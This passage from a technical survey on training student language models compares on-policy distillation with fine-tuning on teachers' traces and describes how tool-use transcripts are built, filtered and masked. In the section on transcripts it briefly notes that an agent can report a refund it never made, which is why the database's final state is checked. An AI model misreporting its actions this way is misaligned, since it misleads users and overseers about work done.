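| Nemotron 3 Ultra | More than ten, and a copy of the student | The token the student sampled | Not in the stated objective |

In the example with three continuations, a loss based on sampled tokens gives −0.85 if the student writes "=" and +1.10 if it writes "is". Comparing the whole vocabulary gives the average directly, without this sampling noise. DeepSeek says that the noise often makes training unstable. In NVIDIA's preliminary tests, however, matching more of the teacher's distribution did consistently worse on some agent benchmarks. NVIDIA suspects that when a student writes something the teacher never would, the teacher's probabilities for what comes next become unreliable, and matching all of them copies more of the error. The two companies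 used different teachers and students, so their results don't show which loss is better.

Comparing the teacher's and student's probabilities over the whole vocabulary also takes a lot of memory. Solar Open 2 has a vocabulary of 196,608 tokens, and storing a probability for each one at every position would take about 26 gigabytes per small batch. Upstage instead sends the teacher's final hidden state, which is 48 times smaller, and recomputes the probabilities in pieces on the student side.

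Upstage does not use a reward for correct outcomes because its RL method would then have to compare several outputs per prompt. Without that reward, one output per prompt is enough, so each batch can cover more prompts. Upstage accepts that, as a result, the student model is unlikely to surpass its teachers.

Xiaomi reports that its student model, MiMo-V2-Flash, rose from 89.3% to 94.1% on AIME 2025, where its teacher scored 93.9%, and from 67.8% to 73.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, where its teacher scored 74.2%. The student closed much less of the gap on BrowseComp, which tests searches for obscure facts on the web, rising from 42.5% to 45.4% while its teacher scored 51.7%. The BrowseComp teacher was the only one of the best teachers that Xiaomi labelled as a product of SFT rather than RL. On a creative writing test, where no specialist beat the student, the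 student's score fell from 90.1% to 86.2%.

Using an earlier version of the student as the teacher can help limit such losses. Thinking Machines fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on a mixture of company documents and chat, which lowered its instruction-following score from 85% to 79%. On-policy distillation with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher brought that score back up to 83%. The model's score on questions about the documents also rose, from 36% to 41%.

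### The case against fine-tuning on specialists' traces

Upstage calls SFT on specialists' traces the naive route. It objects that the student learns from a specialist's text but must continue its own, including any mistakes in it, and argues that this problem is especially serious for a model that must work in every domain at once. The argument is plausible and has a long history in imitation learning research, but the main text of the report includes no experiment that compares the two routes. Solar Open 2's good benchmark scores reflect its whole recipe, so they don't show which route is better.

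Xie and colleagues ran such an experiment on four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. For each model, they used RL to train two sets of three specialists, one set for mathematics, instruction following and agent tasks, and the other for three agent environments. They compared SFT on the specialists' successful traces with multi-teacher on-policy distillation and two methods in between, tuning each method separately. All four methods reached nearly the same accuracy in the specialists' domains. On AIME 2024, for example, the eight-billion-parameter Qwen students scored between 41.0% and 42.5%, and the best specialist scored 41.2%. With the first set of specialists, on-policy distillation took 14.8 times as many GPU-hours of training as SFT, and with the second set it took 23.1 times as many.

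In this comparison, the learning rate alone changed SFT's validation score by up to 11.3 points, and the best rates for training on stored traces were about five times those for on-policy training. A study that uses one rate for both can therefore make SFT look worse than it is. Xie and colleagues also revisited four published comparisons that had favoured on-policy distillation, and its advantage shrank in all four once SFT had its own learning rate and a dataset of filtered traces.

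Their results give Upstage's argument some support outside the specialists' domains. On benchmarks that the specialists hadn't trained for, the eight-billion-parameter Qwen lost 3.0 points after SFT with the first set and 2.0 with the second. With on-policy distillation, it lost 0.8 points with the first set and gained 0.6 with the second.

These compute figures differ from those of Thinking Machines because the two comparisons were set up differently. Thinking Machines estimated how much more SFT a student would need to reach a higher score, and on-policy distillation took less compute because it needed far fewer prompts. Xie and colleagues trained both methods on the same prompts for the same number of passes. SFT was enough to match the specialists, so the extra sampling and scoring in on-policy distillation added little.

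Specialists trained only by RL also tend to stay close to the model they started from. In *Branch and Consolidate*, Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026) studied six specialists that had drifted further through large-scale SFT followed by RL. The work comes mainly from the Chinese video company Kuaishou. The student was Kuaishou's further-trained version of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model. The table shows the share of the specialists' average gain that each method recovered.

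| Method | Gain recovered |
|---|---|
| SFT on the specialists' correct answers | 10.7% |
| Plain multi-teacher on-policy distillation | 30.0% |
| Merging the models' weights, best of three methods | 42.3% |
| The best earlier variant of on-policy distillation | 79.8% |
| The full recipe of Liang and colleagues | 97.0% |

The percentages make the differences look larger than they are, because the specialists averaged only about 3.6 points more than the student (73.67 versus 70.10). The evaluations of four of the six capabilities also relied on the company's private benchmarks. Even so, plain on-policy distillation did poorly too, and it lowered the student's score on agent tasks from 72.90 to 69.26.

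Liang and colleagues trace much of this to low overlap between student and teacher, which they measure as the share of each model's 32 most likely next tokens that also appear in the other's top 32. The initial overlap ranged from 68.8% to 85.5% across specialists. They raise it by averaging the weights of the student and all six specialists before distillation. They then train on prompts that a specialist solves and the original student doesn't, give each teacher equal weight, and use a frozen copy of the merged model to limit forgetting. A short final stage works on any skill that still lags.

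These experiments suggest that Upstage's objection matters little unless the specialists have drifted from the student. In that case, having the student write its own answers isn't enough to solve the problem.

### Why Nemotron 3 Ultra needed a warm-up

NVIDIA had the same problem. It developed its student and specialists in parallel, and trained many of the specialists on SFT data that it did not use for the student. Distilling the specialists directly into the student gave disappointing results. According to NVIDIA, the different SFT data had given the models different ways of reasoning, so the student kept generating text that was out of distribution for its teachers and that they could not score reliably.

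NVIDIA therefore added a brief SFT stage before distillation, using data from the teachers' training distribution. It kept this warm-up small to avoid damaging other skills, and relied on distillation to repair any damage. The table shows the warm-up's effect on three benchmarks. GDPval consists of professional assignments that produce a document or spreadsheet.

| Benchmark | Student before | Distillation without warm-up | Distillation with warm-up | Teacher |
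|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 28.9 | 35.3 | 46.7 | 49.5 |
| BrowseComp | 31.0 | 33.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 25.6 | 26.3 | 26.7 | 32.1 |

Distillation closed 31% of the gap between student and teacher on GDPval without the warm-up and 86% with it. The figures were 10% and 67% on BrowseComp, but only 11% and 17% on Humanity's Last Exam.

NVIDIA doesn't give the student's scores after the warm-up alone, so part of the gain in this comparison may come directly from the new examples rather than from better scoring by the teachers. The scores with warm-up are also from the final model, which went through two rounds of distillation with new specialists trained in between, and NVIDIA doesn't state how many rounds the model without warm-up had. After one round, the main model scored 41.0 on BrowseComp, still well above 33.0, but only 25.9 on Humanity's Last Exam, so the warm-up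 may not have helped on that test.

On-policy distillation showed a weakness on Humanity's Last Exam. NVIDIA thinks much of the reasoning specialist's advantage came from extra SFT and RL, which taught it lines of reasoning that the student rarely wrote, so the teacher had little to reward. A light warm-up was apparently not enough to teach the student this reasoning. Distillation worked much better for behaviors such as using tools or declining to answer, where the student could already produce the right actions but did not choose them often enough.

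NVIDIA suggests two ways to avoid the mismatch but tested neither systematically. One is to give the student and all specialists the same SFT before their training diverges. In *Motif 3*, all six RL specialists start from the general SFT model that later becomes the student. The other is to train the specialists first and fine-tune the student on their answers before distillation. Xiaomi had already done something similar, using specialist checkpoints to generate the responses for the millions of examples in MiMo-V2-Flash's first SFT stage. *InfiX-V1* (2026) takes a third approach, merging the weights of several SFT models to form the student and then distilling RL specialists into it.

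The distillation stage also uses stored traces. Full agent runs vary so much in length that they slow training, so for most agent tasks NVIDIA had the student write only a single turn. In its office tasks, these turns began at chosen points in recorded runs of another strong model, so the student took an on-policy action in response to an off-policy history.

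## Records of tool use

The recorded runs from which NVIDIA's student took its single turns are tool-use transcripts. Each one stores a task, the model's actions, the results the tools returned, and the outcome. A team can produce worked mathematics solutions with only problems and a teacher, but transcripts also require something for the teacher to act on, such as a website, a database or a folder of code.

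### What a transcript contains

The table shows an invented transcript from an online shop whose support agent has two tools.

| Part | Contents | Source | In the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool definitions | get_order(order_id) looks up an order; refund_order(order_id, amount) returns money | The shop's developers | No |
| Task | A request to refund order 4471 if it hasn't shipped | A customer | No |
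| Reasoning | "I need to check whether it has shipped." | The teacher | Yes |
| Call | get_order(4471), then a marker that ends the call | The teacher | Yes |
| Result | Shipped: no. Total: $38.50 | The database | No |
| Reasoning | "It hasn't shipped, so I can refund the full amount." | The teacher | Yes |
| Call | refund_order(4471, 38.50), then the end marker | The teacher | Yes |
| Result | Refund accepted | The database | No |
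| Reply | A message confirming the refund of $38.50 | The teacher | Yes |
| Final state | The database lists order 4471 as refunded and nothing else has changed | The database | Not part of the text; the verifier reads it |

As in the earlier calculator example, the loss covers only what the agent writes. If it also covered the tool results, the student might continue past its own call and generate "Shipped: no" without waiting for the database. The end marker has to stay in the loss because the program that runs the tools waits for it before executing the call.

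Tool results can also dominate the loss. For example, an agent might read a 2,000-token web page, with an average loss of 1.0 per token, and then write 50 tokens with an average loss of 0.2. Without a mask, the page would account for 2,000 of the total loss of 2,010.

The final state matters because an agent can report a refund it never made. Checking the database catches this error, which a check of the reply might miss.

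A team can train on a whole transcript or divide it into steps. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (Lù and Reddy, 2026) made a training example from each step of an agent's run on a website. The context contained the goal, a screenshot and a text description of the page, and the target was the agent's reasoning and next action. The 2,322 runs produced 16,353 examples, or about seven per run.

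### Templates and harnesses

Before training, a chat template turns the record into a single string, with special markers for the start and end of each message. When the model is in use, a program called a harness reads the model's tool calls, runs the tools and adds the results to the context. The student learns the conventions of both the template and the harness. One harness may accept terminal commands, while another provides separate functions for opening and editing files. A student trained only with the first may find the right fix for a bug but send its edits in a form that the second can't read.

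The harness also affects the scores of a model that has had no agent training. *Data Recipes for Agentic Models* (Raoof, Zhuang et al., 2026) reports that Qwen3-8B solved 5.3% of a 100-problem subset of SWE-bench Verified in Terminus-2, a terminal-based harness. On the full benchmark, its best score in any harness tested was 13.2%. The comparison is rough because the problem sets differ, but a gap of this size could easily be mistaken for an effect of training data.

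Templates can cause a subtler mismatch between training and deployment. Some delete the reasoning from earlier turns to save space. If the training examples keep that reasoning, the student learns to rely on text that will be missing when it is deployed.

Some teams have tried to make student models less dependent on one format. *TOUCAN* (Xu, Meza Soria et al., 2025) generated runs with two agent frameworks. *Simulating Complex Multi-Turn Tool Calling Interactions in Stateless Execution Environments* (Crouse, Abdelaziz et al., 2026) replaced function and parameter names with random strings, so that the student had to read the tool definitions instead of memorising names.

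### How teams make transcripts

Toolformer, which Meta published in February 2023, used a 6.7-billion-parameter model to insert possible tool calls into ordinary text. The tools included a calculator, a calendar and a search engine. The researchers ran the calls and kept those whose results made the following words easier to predict. After fine-tuning on this text, the model did better than the much larger GPT-3 on several sets of arithmetic word problems. But it made each call independently, so it couldn't use one tool's result as the input to the next.

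ToolLLM followed in July 2023 with a dataset of chained tool calls. ChatGPT wrote tasks involving more than 16,000 online services, then searched for sequences of calls that would complete each task, which produced about 126,000 solved examples. Many of the services later changed or disappeared, so other researchers built a simulated version of ToolLLM's benchmark to get repeatable scores.

**Simulated tools.** A language model can simulate the tools, which avoids this problem and requires only their descriptions. Crouse and colleagues do this in DiGiT-TC, and they also reverse the usual order by generating the calls before the request. A model first plans a set of linked calls, such as finding a film's showtimes and then booking two seats for the first one. It then writes a request that mentions only some of them, such as one for two tickets. The student must therefore infer that it needs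 to look up the showtimes. To catch bad examples, a model predicts the calls again from the request alone, and the method discards the example if the essential ones are missing.

The team generated 5,000 conversations with gpt-oss-120b. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on them raised its score on the multi-turn part of BFCL-v3, a function-calling benchmark, from 9.3% to 27.0%. In a test with 2,000 examples, the score was 24.1% with the full method, 15.0% when every call was explicit in the request, and 15.9% without the second prediction. On τ²-bench, a customer service simulation in which the database really changes, the average rose only from 17.0% to 17.6%, with a gain on airline tasks and a loss on telecom ones.

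Xu and colleagues used live tools to build their dataset, Toucan. They began with about 2,800 servers that follow the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools. They kept the 871 that were reachable over the web and needed no outside credentials, then narrowed these to the 495 whose tools worked in a trial. Five models wrote the tasks, and three of them also carried the tasks out, producing 1.5 million runs. The tool results are real, but the rule about credentials excludes most tools that would act on a user's own email, calendar or bank account.

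**Code in containers.** Software tasks can run in a container, an isolated copy of a project with everything it needs. SWE-smith (2025) takes a working project and introduces bugs that make some of its existing tests fail. A model then describes the problem as a user might report it, and an attempt to fix it succeeds if the tests pass again. SWE-smith produced about 50,000 tasks from 128 projects. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on records of 5,016 successful attempts by Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 40.2% on SWE-bench Verified. Running the tests is an easy way to check the final code, but it can miss errors the tests don't cover.

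**Simulated users.** Customer-service agents also need a user to talk to. APIGen-MT (2025), from Salesforce, first generates a blueprint containing a request and the correct actions. After models review the blueprint, one model plays the customer and another plays the agent, and the conversation can be checked against the correct actions. The agent uses executable tools from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. Simulated users add some randomness, so the same agent can fail in a conversation and succeed when it is replayed.

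The table compares three of these datasets on the multi-turn part of BFCL-v3, using scores from Crouse and colleagues and Xu and colleagues.

| Dataset | Source of tool results | Size | Student | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APIGen-MT | Executed benchmark tools | 5,000 conversations | Llama-3.1-8B | 9.3% | 69.1% |
| DiGiT-TC | A model's simulation | 5,000 conversations | Llama-3.1-8B | 9.3% | 27.0% |
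| Toucan | 495 live servers | 1.5 million runs | Qwen2.5-7B | 12.9% | 22.6% |
| Toucan | 495 live servers | 1.5 million runs | Qwen2.5-32B | 26.4% | 46.5% |

The number of runs evidently predicts the gain poorly. APIGen-MT's advantage over DiGiT-TC may come from its executable tools and known correct actions, but APIGen-MT also relied on stronger teachers. Crouse and colleagues expect their method to perform worse than one that makes full use of a real environment, when such an environment is available. They designed it for cases where security or cost rules out using a real environment.

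Moonshot AI combined several of these methods for Kimi K2 (2025), a trillion-parameter model. It collected more than 3,000 real tool definitions, used models to generate over 20,000 more, and simulated both tools and users. The simulator tracked changes between calls and sometimes returned partial failures. Moonshot used real containers for programming tasks. Kimi K2 scored 65.8% on SWE-bench Verified, but the company didn't publish an experiment that isolates the contribution of the simulated runs.

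### Recordings of people at work

People can also supply the actions. Mind2Web (2023) recorded annotators carrying out about 2,000 tasks on 137 websites, and OpenCUA (2025) collected about 22,600 recordings of people using desktop applications on three operating systems. Such recordings show what people do but not why, so OpenCUA used a model to write plausible reasoning for each action. This reasoning may not match what the person thought.

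In 2026, AI companies began looking for this kind of data in ordinary jobs. Wired reported in January that OpenAI was asking contractors to upload real assignments and finished files from past and current jobs, after removing confidential details, so that it could compare its agents with people. Reuters reported in April that Meta planned to record US employees' mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work applications to train its models.

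A finished spreadsheet provides a realistic task and a standard for judging the result, but it omits the steps, so an agent still has to produce the transcript. Recorded keystrokes provide the steps, including detours and corrections that nobody would think to write down. However, much of what guides an employee never appears on the screen. If someone changes a delivery date after a phone call, the recording shows the change but not the call, and a model trained on it learns to make such changes without a reason.

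### What OpenThoughts-Agent tested

Raoof and colleagues ran more than 100 controlled experiments for OpenThoughts-Agent, the agent counterpart of OpenThoughts3. For each experiment in the main series, they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 10,000 runs, which took 160 GPU-hours. They then tested the model three times on each of three benchmarks: 100 problems from SWE-bench Verified, the 89 terminal tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, and TBLite, a set of 100 similar tasks that gives a quicker signal. A compressed version of the open model GLM-4.7 generated the training runs, except in experiments that compared teachers.

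The source of the tasks mattered more than any other choice. The table ranks seven of the 95 sources by their average score on the three benchmarks, weighted equally. All scores are percentages.

| Rank | Source of tasks | SWE-bench Verified (100) | TBLite | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | SWE-smith, artificial bugs in real software | 32.3 | 17.6 | 6.4 |
| 2 | Super User, people's questions about computers | 13.3 | 16.7 | 10.9 |
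| 3 | Tezos, people's questions about a blockchain | 16.3 | 16.9 | 9.4 |
| 4 | IssueTasks, artificial software issues | 24.0 | 16.4 | 6.7 |
| 45 | Mind2Web, tasks on websites | 8.7 | 15.3 | 5.6 |
| 90 | Code Contests, competition problems | 2.3 | 11.1 | 2.3 |
| 95 | AgentTuning-OS, operating-system tasks | 0.0 | 5.6 | 0.4 |

No source was best at everything. SWE-smith's tasks led on software repair, while people's questions about computers led on Terminal-Bench. The high rank of Tezos is odd, especially since its 10,000 runs must have repeated its 997 distinct questions many times. With 95 candidates and standard errors of one to two points, luck probably affected the order near the top, but it can't explain the gap between top and bottom. We can learn little about human recordings from Mind2Web's rank, because the experiment used its tasks but had a model produce new runs.

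Choosing among the tasks improved results, but having a model rewrite them to be harder or more constrained didn't reliably help. Students averaged 17.4% when trained on the tasks for which GPT-5 wrote its longest responses, compared with 14.1% for a random choice. Training on the tasks with the shortest responses also beat the random choice, at 16.0%. Difficulty may therefore not fully explain the gains, though the usual explanation is that long responses identify hard tasks.

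The team then had five teachers carry out the same mixture of tasks.

| Teacher | SWE-bench Verified (100) | TBLite | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7, compressed | 28.0 | 17.9 | 8.6 | 18.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 33.3 | 14.2 | 8.2 | 18.6 |
| GLM-5 | 33.0 | 14.3 | 7.5 | 18.3 |
| GLM-4.6, compressed | 26.0 | 17.0 | 6.4 | 16.5 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 21.7 | 10.4 | 3.8 | 11.9 |

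GPT-5.3-Codex was the strongest of the five on these benchmarks but clearly the weakest teacher. It is much less certain which teacher was best. GLM-4.7 ranks first when the benchmarks are weighted equally, but Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 have slightly higher plain averages and did better on software repair.

Raoof and colleagues didn't test why GPT-5.3-Codex was a poor teacher. OpenAI doesn't return its models' full reasoning, so the transcripts may have included the model's actions but too little of the reasoning behind them. Its style may also have been a poor match for the student, as with GPT-OSS, which solved mathematics problems well but was a poor teacher for every student in Yang's comparison.

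The last choice was which runs to keep. Removing runs with fewer than five turns gave an average of 19.9%, compared with 18.4% for removing runs that hit a time limit and 17.1% for removing runs by subagents, which are helpers that the main agent starts. Longer runs might have helped only by giving the student more text to train on. To check, the team built two sets of about 145 million tokens each, one with 9,859 runs of at least five turns and the other with 14,470 runs chosen at random.

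| Training data, equal tokens | SWE-bench Verified (100) | TBLite | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs of at least five turns | 24.7 | 18.4 | 10.9 | 18.0 |
| Random runs | 19.3 | 17.1 | 7.1 | 14.5 |

Training on the longer runs still gave a score 3.5 points higher, so the amount of text doesn't explain the gain. The filter may help because tasks that take many turns tend to be harder, or because long runs give the agent more chances to react to unexpected results. The experiment can't separate these effects.

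The team produced its final dataset of 100,000 runs with GLM-4.7, the four best task sources and the five-turn filter. It fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on this dataset and compared the result with Nemotron-Terminal-32B, which NVIDIA trained from the same model on 264,000 runs. The table gives each model's best score across two harnesses, in per cent.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-32B | Nemotron-Terminal-32B | OpenThinkerAgent-32B |
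|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 29.1 | 41.9 | 54.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.5 | 25.1 | 26.2 |
| Aider Polyglot, editing code in several languages | 28.9 | 24.9 | 32.4 |
| BFCL-Parity, function calling | 68.3 | 69.1 | 85.9 |
| MedAgentBench, work with patient records | 6.8 | 62.6 | 47.8 |
| GAIA-127, general assistant tasks | 9.7 | 22.3 | 23.6 |
| FinanceAgent-Terminal | 9.3 | 40.7 | 44.0 |
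| Average | 22.8 | 40.9 | 44.8 |

The team didn't use the last five benchmarks while developing the data, so the gains on them suggest that the student learned more than how to do the tasks it was tested on during development. The student's lead over Nemotron-Terminal comes mostly from software repair and function calling. The two are close on Terminal-Bench, and Nemotron-Terminal is well ahead on patient records.

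### Cutting the reasoning short

Agent transcripts are long, and one way to shorten them is to trim the reasoning between actions. Lù and Reddy tested how this affects training, using runs by Gemini 3 Pro on copies of six websites, including a shop, a forum and a map. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on the same 2,322 runs with the reasoning complete, removed, or cut off after a fixed number of characters. The original reasoning blocks averaged about 1,000 characters.

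| Reasoning in the training data | Success on 381 WebArena tasks |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 31.0% |
| Complete | 41.5% |
| Removed | 33.6% |
| Cut to 500 characters per block | 31.0% |
| Cut to 250 characters per block | 26.8% |

Cutting the reasoning short was worse than removing it, and the harsher cut left the student below its starting point. Lù and Reddy suggest that the student learned to stop mid-thought. A truncated block often loses its conclusion, so the action that follows no longer has a visible reason. With 381 tasks, each score has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so the difference between 33.6% and 31.0% could be due to chance, though the result for 250 characters is less likely to be.

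The safest way to save space is therefore to have the teacher reason more briefly, which may also improve results. Gemini 3 Pro completed more tasks on all six sites with a reduced thinking budget, and a student trained on its high-budget runs reached only 24.4%. The visible reasoning in the high-budget runs was no longer than in the reduced-budget ones, and Lù and Reddy think the model did more of its reasoning out of view.

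### Mistakes and recoveries

The simplest way to deal with a failed run is to discard it. Lù and Reddy found that this helped. Their student model scored 41.5% when they discarded the runs that a judging model had marked as failures, and 37.0% when they kept all 2,999 runs. Xu and colleagues went further and dropped runs in which a tool returned an error, even if the agent might have recovered.

Li and colleagues warn that this kind of cleaning removes the failed actions, retries and recoveries that show which decisions mattered. Suppose the shop's agent writes the order number as "#4471" and gets an error. A student trained only on perfect transcripts has no example of what to do next and may repeat the same call. Li and colleagues recommend publishing runs that others can replay, including the failures, retries and changes of state.

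Keeping the mistake in the loss has the opposite drawback, since SFT then makes the student more likely to write "#4471". Loss masking avoids both drawbacks by keeping the bad call and the error message in the context while applying the loss only to the corrected call. SWE-Lego (2026), a dataset for software agents, masks erroneous steps in this way. The method works best when the tool reports an error. If an agent reads the wrong file and gets no error message, a person or an automated check has to identify the wasted step before it can be masked.

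Crouse and colleagues instead add artificial errors. A model predicts a wrong call, and another prompt produces an error message that points to the right one. In their example, a customer wants a new account with a secure 16-character password. The agent makes up a password and tries to register the account. The registration tool returns an error saying that the call needs a length and a choice of character types, which are inputs to the password generator. A real registration tool would probably have accepted the password. The student learns to expect error messages that hint at the next step, which real tools seldom provide.

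The measured benefit was also small. In the test with 2,000 examples, the artificial errors raised the overall score from 23.3% to 24.1%. They raised scores on long conversations but lowered them on requests with a missing function or missing information, where an agent most needs to notice that something is wrong.

Discarding failures also removes the hardest tasks, and relabelling a failed run with an easier goal doesn't bring them back. In *PROOF-Gen*, Ta, Zhu and Shayandeh (2026) describe how Apple tries to recover them. They first had GPT-4o attempt 278 τ²-bench tasks three times each, and 57% of the attempts failed. In two-thirds of the failures, the agent had made more than half of the required calls correctly. The paper calls these near misses, though such a run could have only three of five calls right. The examples it gives are closer to success. In one, the agent carried out most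 of the steps to restore a traveller's mobile data but never switched on roaming.

PROOF-Gen gives a failed run and the verifier's feedback to a stronger model, GPT-5.1, which writes a page of guidance for that one task. GPT-4o then starts the task again with the guidance in its prompt. If GPT-4o fails again, GPT-5.1 revises the guidance, up to ten times. Once a run passes, Apple deletes the guidance and adds the run to the training data.

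On 300 failed telecom tasks, this method produced 279 passing runs, or 93%. Fifteen of those runs needed no guidance and passed because the simulated user behaved differently. The quality of the diagnosis strongly affected the results. On a separate set of 82 failures, guidance from GPT-5.1 led to success in 98% of cases, compared with 24% for GPT-4o's own guidance. The method recovered only 34% of failures on a version of BFCL, where GPT-4o had already solved the easier half of the tasks.

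Deleting the guidance could cause the same problem as deleting an answer the teacher has seen, but the problem is less serious here because the guidance mostly describes procedures that apply to many tasks, such as the order in which to check a phone's settings. A student can learn these procedures as it can learn a safety policy. Ta and colleagues also audited the guidance and found no leaked facts.

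Training two small models on GPT-4o's original successes alone made more of their individual calls correct but didn't raise the share of tasks they completed on either benchmark. When the training data also included the recovered runs, a four-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 13.2% to 52.9% on telecom tasks, and a small Gemma model rose from 23.1% to 33.3%. GPT-4o scored 20.5%. A task counted as solved if any of three attempts succeeded.

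These figures probably overstate the value of recovering failures in particular. When Ta and colleagues added the recovered runs, the telecom training set grew from 158 runs to 437, so the student had nearly three times as much data as well as harder tasks. The training and test tasks may also share templates and differ only in details. Training with the method produced a much smaller gain in an Apple product, where a model that runs on users' devices completed 1.5 percentage points more of its goals, but the gain appeared in every language and region tested.

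PROOF-Gen's recovered runs show the student how to complete a hard task, but each one starts over and avoids the earlier mistake. They contain no examples of correcting a mistake partway through, such as noticing, after ten minutes of looking elsewhere, that roaming is off. To show this, a transcript has to include the kind of mistake the student makes, which is one reason some teams let the student begin a run and have a teacher continue it.

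## The gap between the data and the student's own outputs

Ordinary SFT on a teacher's transcripts trains the student to predict each token after a prefix that the teacher wrote, but in use the student continues a prefix that it wrote itself. Once an agent trained on flawless transcripts makes a mistake, its context no longer resembles its training data, and further mistakes become more likely. If the student instead begins a run and a teacher finishes it, the student trains on situations that its own actions created.

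### How small errors compound

The problem grows with the length of a run. If each step has a 1% chance of leaving the states that the training data covers, the probability of leaving them at some point is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%, for a 200-step run and about 10% for a ten-step run.

In robotics, training on complete demonstrations goes by the name of behaviour cloning. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that its worst-case error grows with the square of the task's length. If J is the expected total cost of a run of T steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1, then:

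J(student) ≤ J(teacher) + εT²

Here ε is the probability that the student chooses a different action from the teacher, averaged over the states the teacher visits. The square appears because a mistake at the first step can spoil all T steps, a mistake at the second can spoil T − 1, and so on. If all the mistakes come at the first step, the total is at most εT². If they are spread evenly over the run, it is at most ε × T(T + 1)/2, about half as much. With an even spread and ε = 0.0001, the bound is about 0.5 spoiled steps in a run of 100 and 2 in a run of 200, so doubling the length roughly quadruples it.

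The bound covers the worst case, in which the student never recovers from a mistake, and it counts every departure from the teacher's action as an error. Real agents usually do better, since an agent that opens the wrong file can open the right one next, and many different actions are equally good. The bound explains why long runs are fragile, but it doesn't predict how often a given agent will fail. For example, with ε = 0.01 and T = 200, it allows an extra cost of 400, although a whole run can cost at most 200.

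In *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections*, a post from the data company Scale AI, Lauffer measured the drift in software agents. The method turns each partial run into a vector with a text-embedding model, fits a normal distribution to the vectors at each turn, and compares the student's distribution with the expert's. The two distributions moved steadily apart over a run, even though the students had trained on the expert's runs. A student with 32 billion parameters drifted about as much as one with 7 billion. Different runs by the expert stayed close together, so the drift was not just a result of longer histories. However, drift does not always mean failure, because a student also moves away from the expert when it fixes a bug in a different but valid way.

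### Measuring the mismatch

The simplest measure of this gap is the student's average loss per token on the data before training. A loss of 0.57 corresponds to a typical token probability of about 57%, and a loss of 0.86 to about 42%.

Average loss can hide the tokens that matter most. Suppose a student gives probability 0.9 to each of 990 tokens in a 1,000-token trace and 0.0001 to each of the other ten. Its average loss is only about 0.20, so the trace seems close to the student's own outputs. But if those ten tokens begin the key steps, the student will almost never reach the text that follows them when it generates on its own.

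Comparing the two models' most likely next tokens gives more detail. Liang and colleagues did this for specialists by measuring the overlap of top-32 tokens. This requires the teacher's probabilities and a decision about how many are worth keeping. In *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation*, Ghita and Desai (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 student to match a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher at every position in 536,258 stored responses. They kept only the teacher's most likely tokens at each position and rescaled their probabilities to add up to 1.

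At 93.4% of positions, 15 of the 151,936 tokens in the vocabulary held at least 99% of the teacher's probability. Students trained on those 15 averaged 47.7% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 47.4% for students trained on the whole vocabulary. That cutoff was too low for another model family. A Nemotron student did well with 131 tokens, but with 26 or fewer it never wrote the tag that ends its reasoning. Even for Qwen, the researchers had to add the reasoning tags to the retained set.

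A dataset can store the useful part of a teacher's probabilities alongside its text. The file for the whole corpus took up 116 gigabytes, and reading it instead of running the teacher cut the time per training step by 38%. But the probabilities still followed prefixes from the stored text rather than from the student's own outputs. Every student, including those trained on the teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, scored lower on MMLU-Pro than the original 1.7-billion-parameter model. Ghita and Desai attribute this to drift caused by training on the corpus.

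### Fitting traces to the student

Another approach keeps the SFT loss and makes the data more like the student's own output. *Finetuning with Sampling* (2026) describes its method this way. In *Beyond the Answer*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) do this by editing the student's drafts. Their method, ReDiST, is for questions that require combining facts from several supplied passages.

In ReDiST, the student first writes four drafts for each question. If any draft has the right answer, a rewriting model revises it against the passages, removing unsupported claims and spelling out the links between facts. If all four are wrong, the rewriting model also receives the correct answer and repairs the best draft. A frozen copy of the student then reads each version together with the question and passages. ReDiST keeps the versions that lead this copy to answer correctly, and trains the student on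 the one that makes the copy most confident in the correct answer.

The table shows the percentage of questions to which Qwen3-8B gave exactly the right answer. All the training questions came from MuSiQue, and the other two benchmarks test transfer.

| Training data | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2 | 51.6 | 50.3 |
| Answers without reasoning | 56.2 | 47.9 | 49.7 |
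| The student's own correct traces | 42.6 | 52.1 | 51.2 |
| The student's own traces, chosen by the frozen copy | 55.2 | 57.7 | 55.0 |
| Traces chosen by their probability under the student | 54.6 | 60.0 | 59.7 |
| Traces chosen by Yang's score for familiarity and novelty | 56.8 | 62.4 | 60.0 |
| Rewrites made without the student's draft | 55.4 | 48.3 | 57.0 |
| ReDiST | 58.4 | 68.6 | 63.3 |

The comparison with rewrites made without the draft is the most direct test of fitting a trace to the student, because the rewriting model had the same passages and the same access to answers in both cases. Leaving out the draft lowered the student's score on 2WikiMultiHopQA by 20.3 points, to below its score before training. On MuSiQue, the training task, the drop was only 3.0 points, so testing on that task alone would have missed most of the effect.

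With a four-billion-parameter student, choosing traces by their probability scored 63.5% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, compared with 63.0% for ReDiST. Each score comes from 1,000 questions and has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so small differences like this one are uncertain. The frozen copy can't verify the reasoning in a trace, because it also has the passages and may find the answer even when the trace is faulty.

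Repairing wrong drafts helped, even though the rewriting model sees the answer. Without repairs, the score on 2WikiMultiHopQA fell from 68.6% to 62.6%. Nguyen and Trinh found that traces written with the answer in view tended to mention it. That risk is probably lower here because the student also receives the passages that contain the supporting facts.

### Letting the teacher take over

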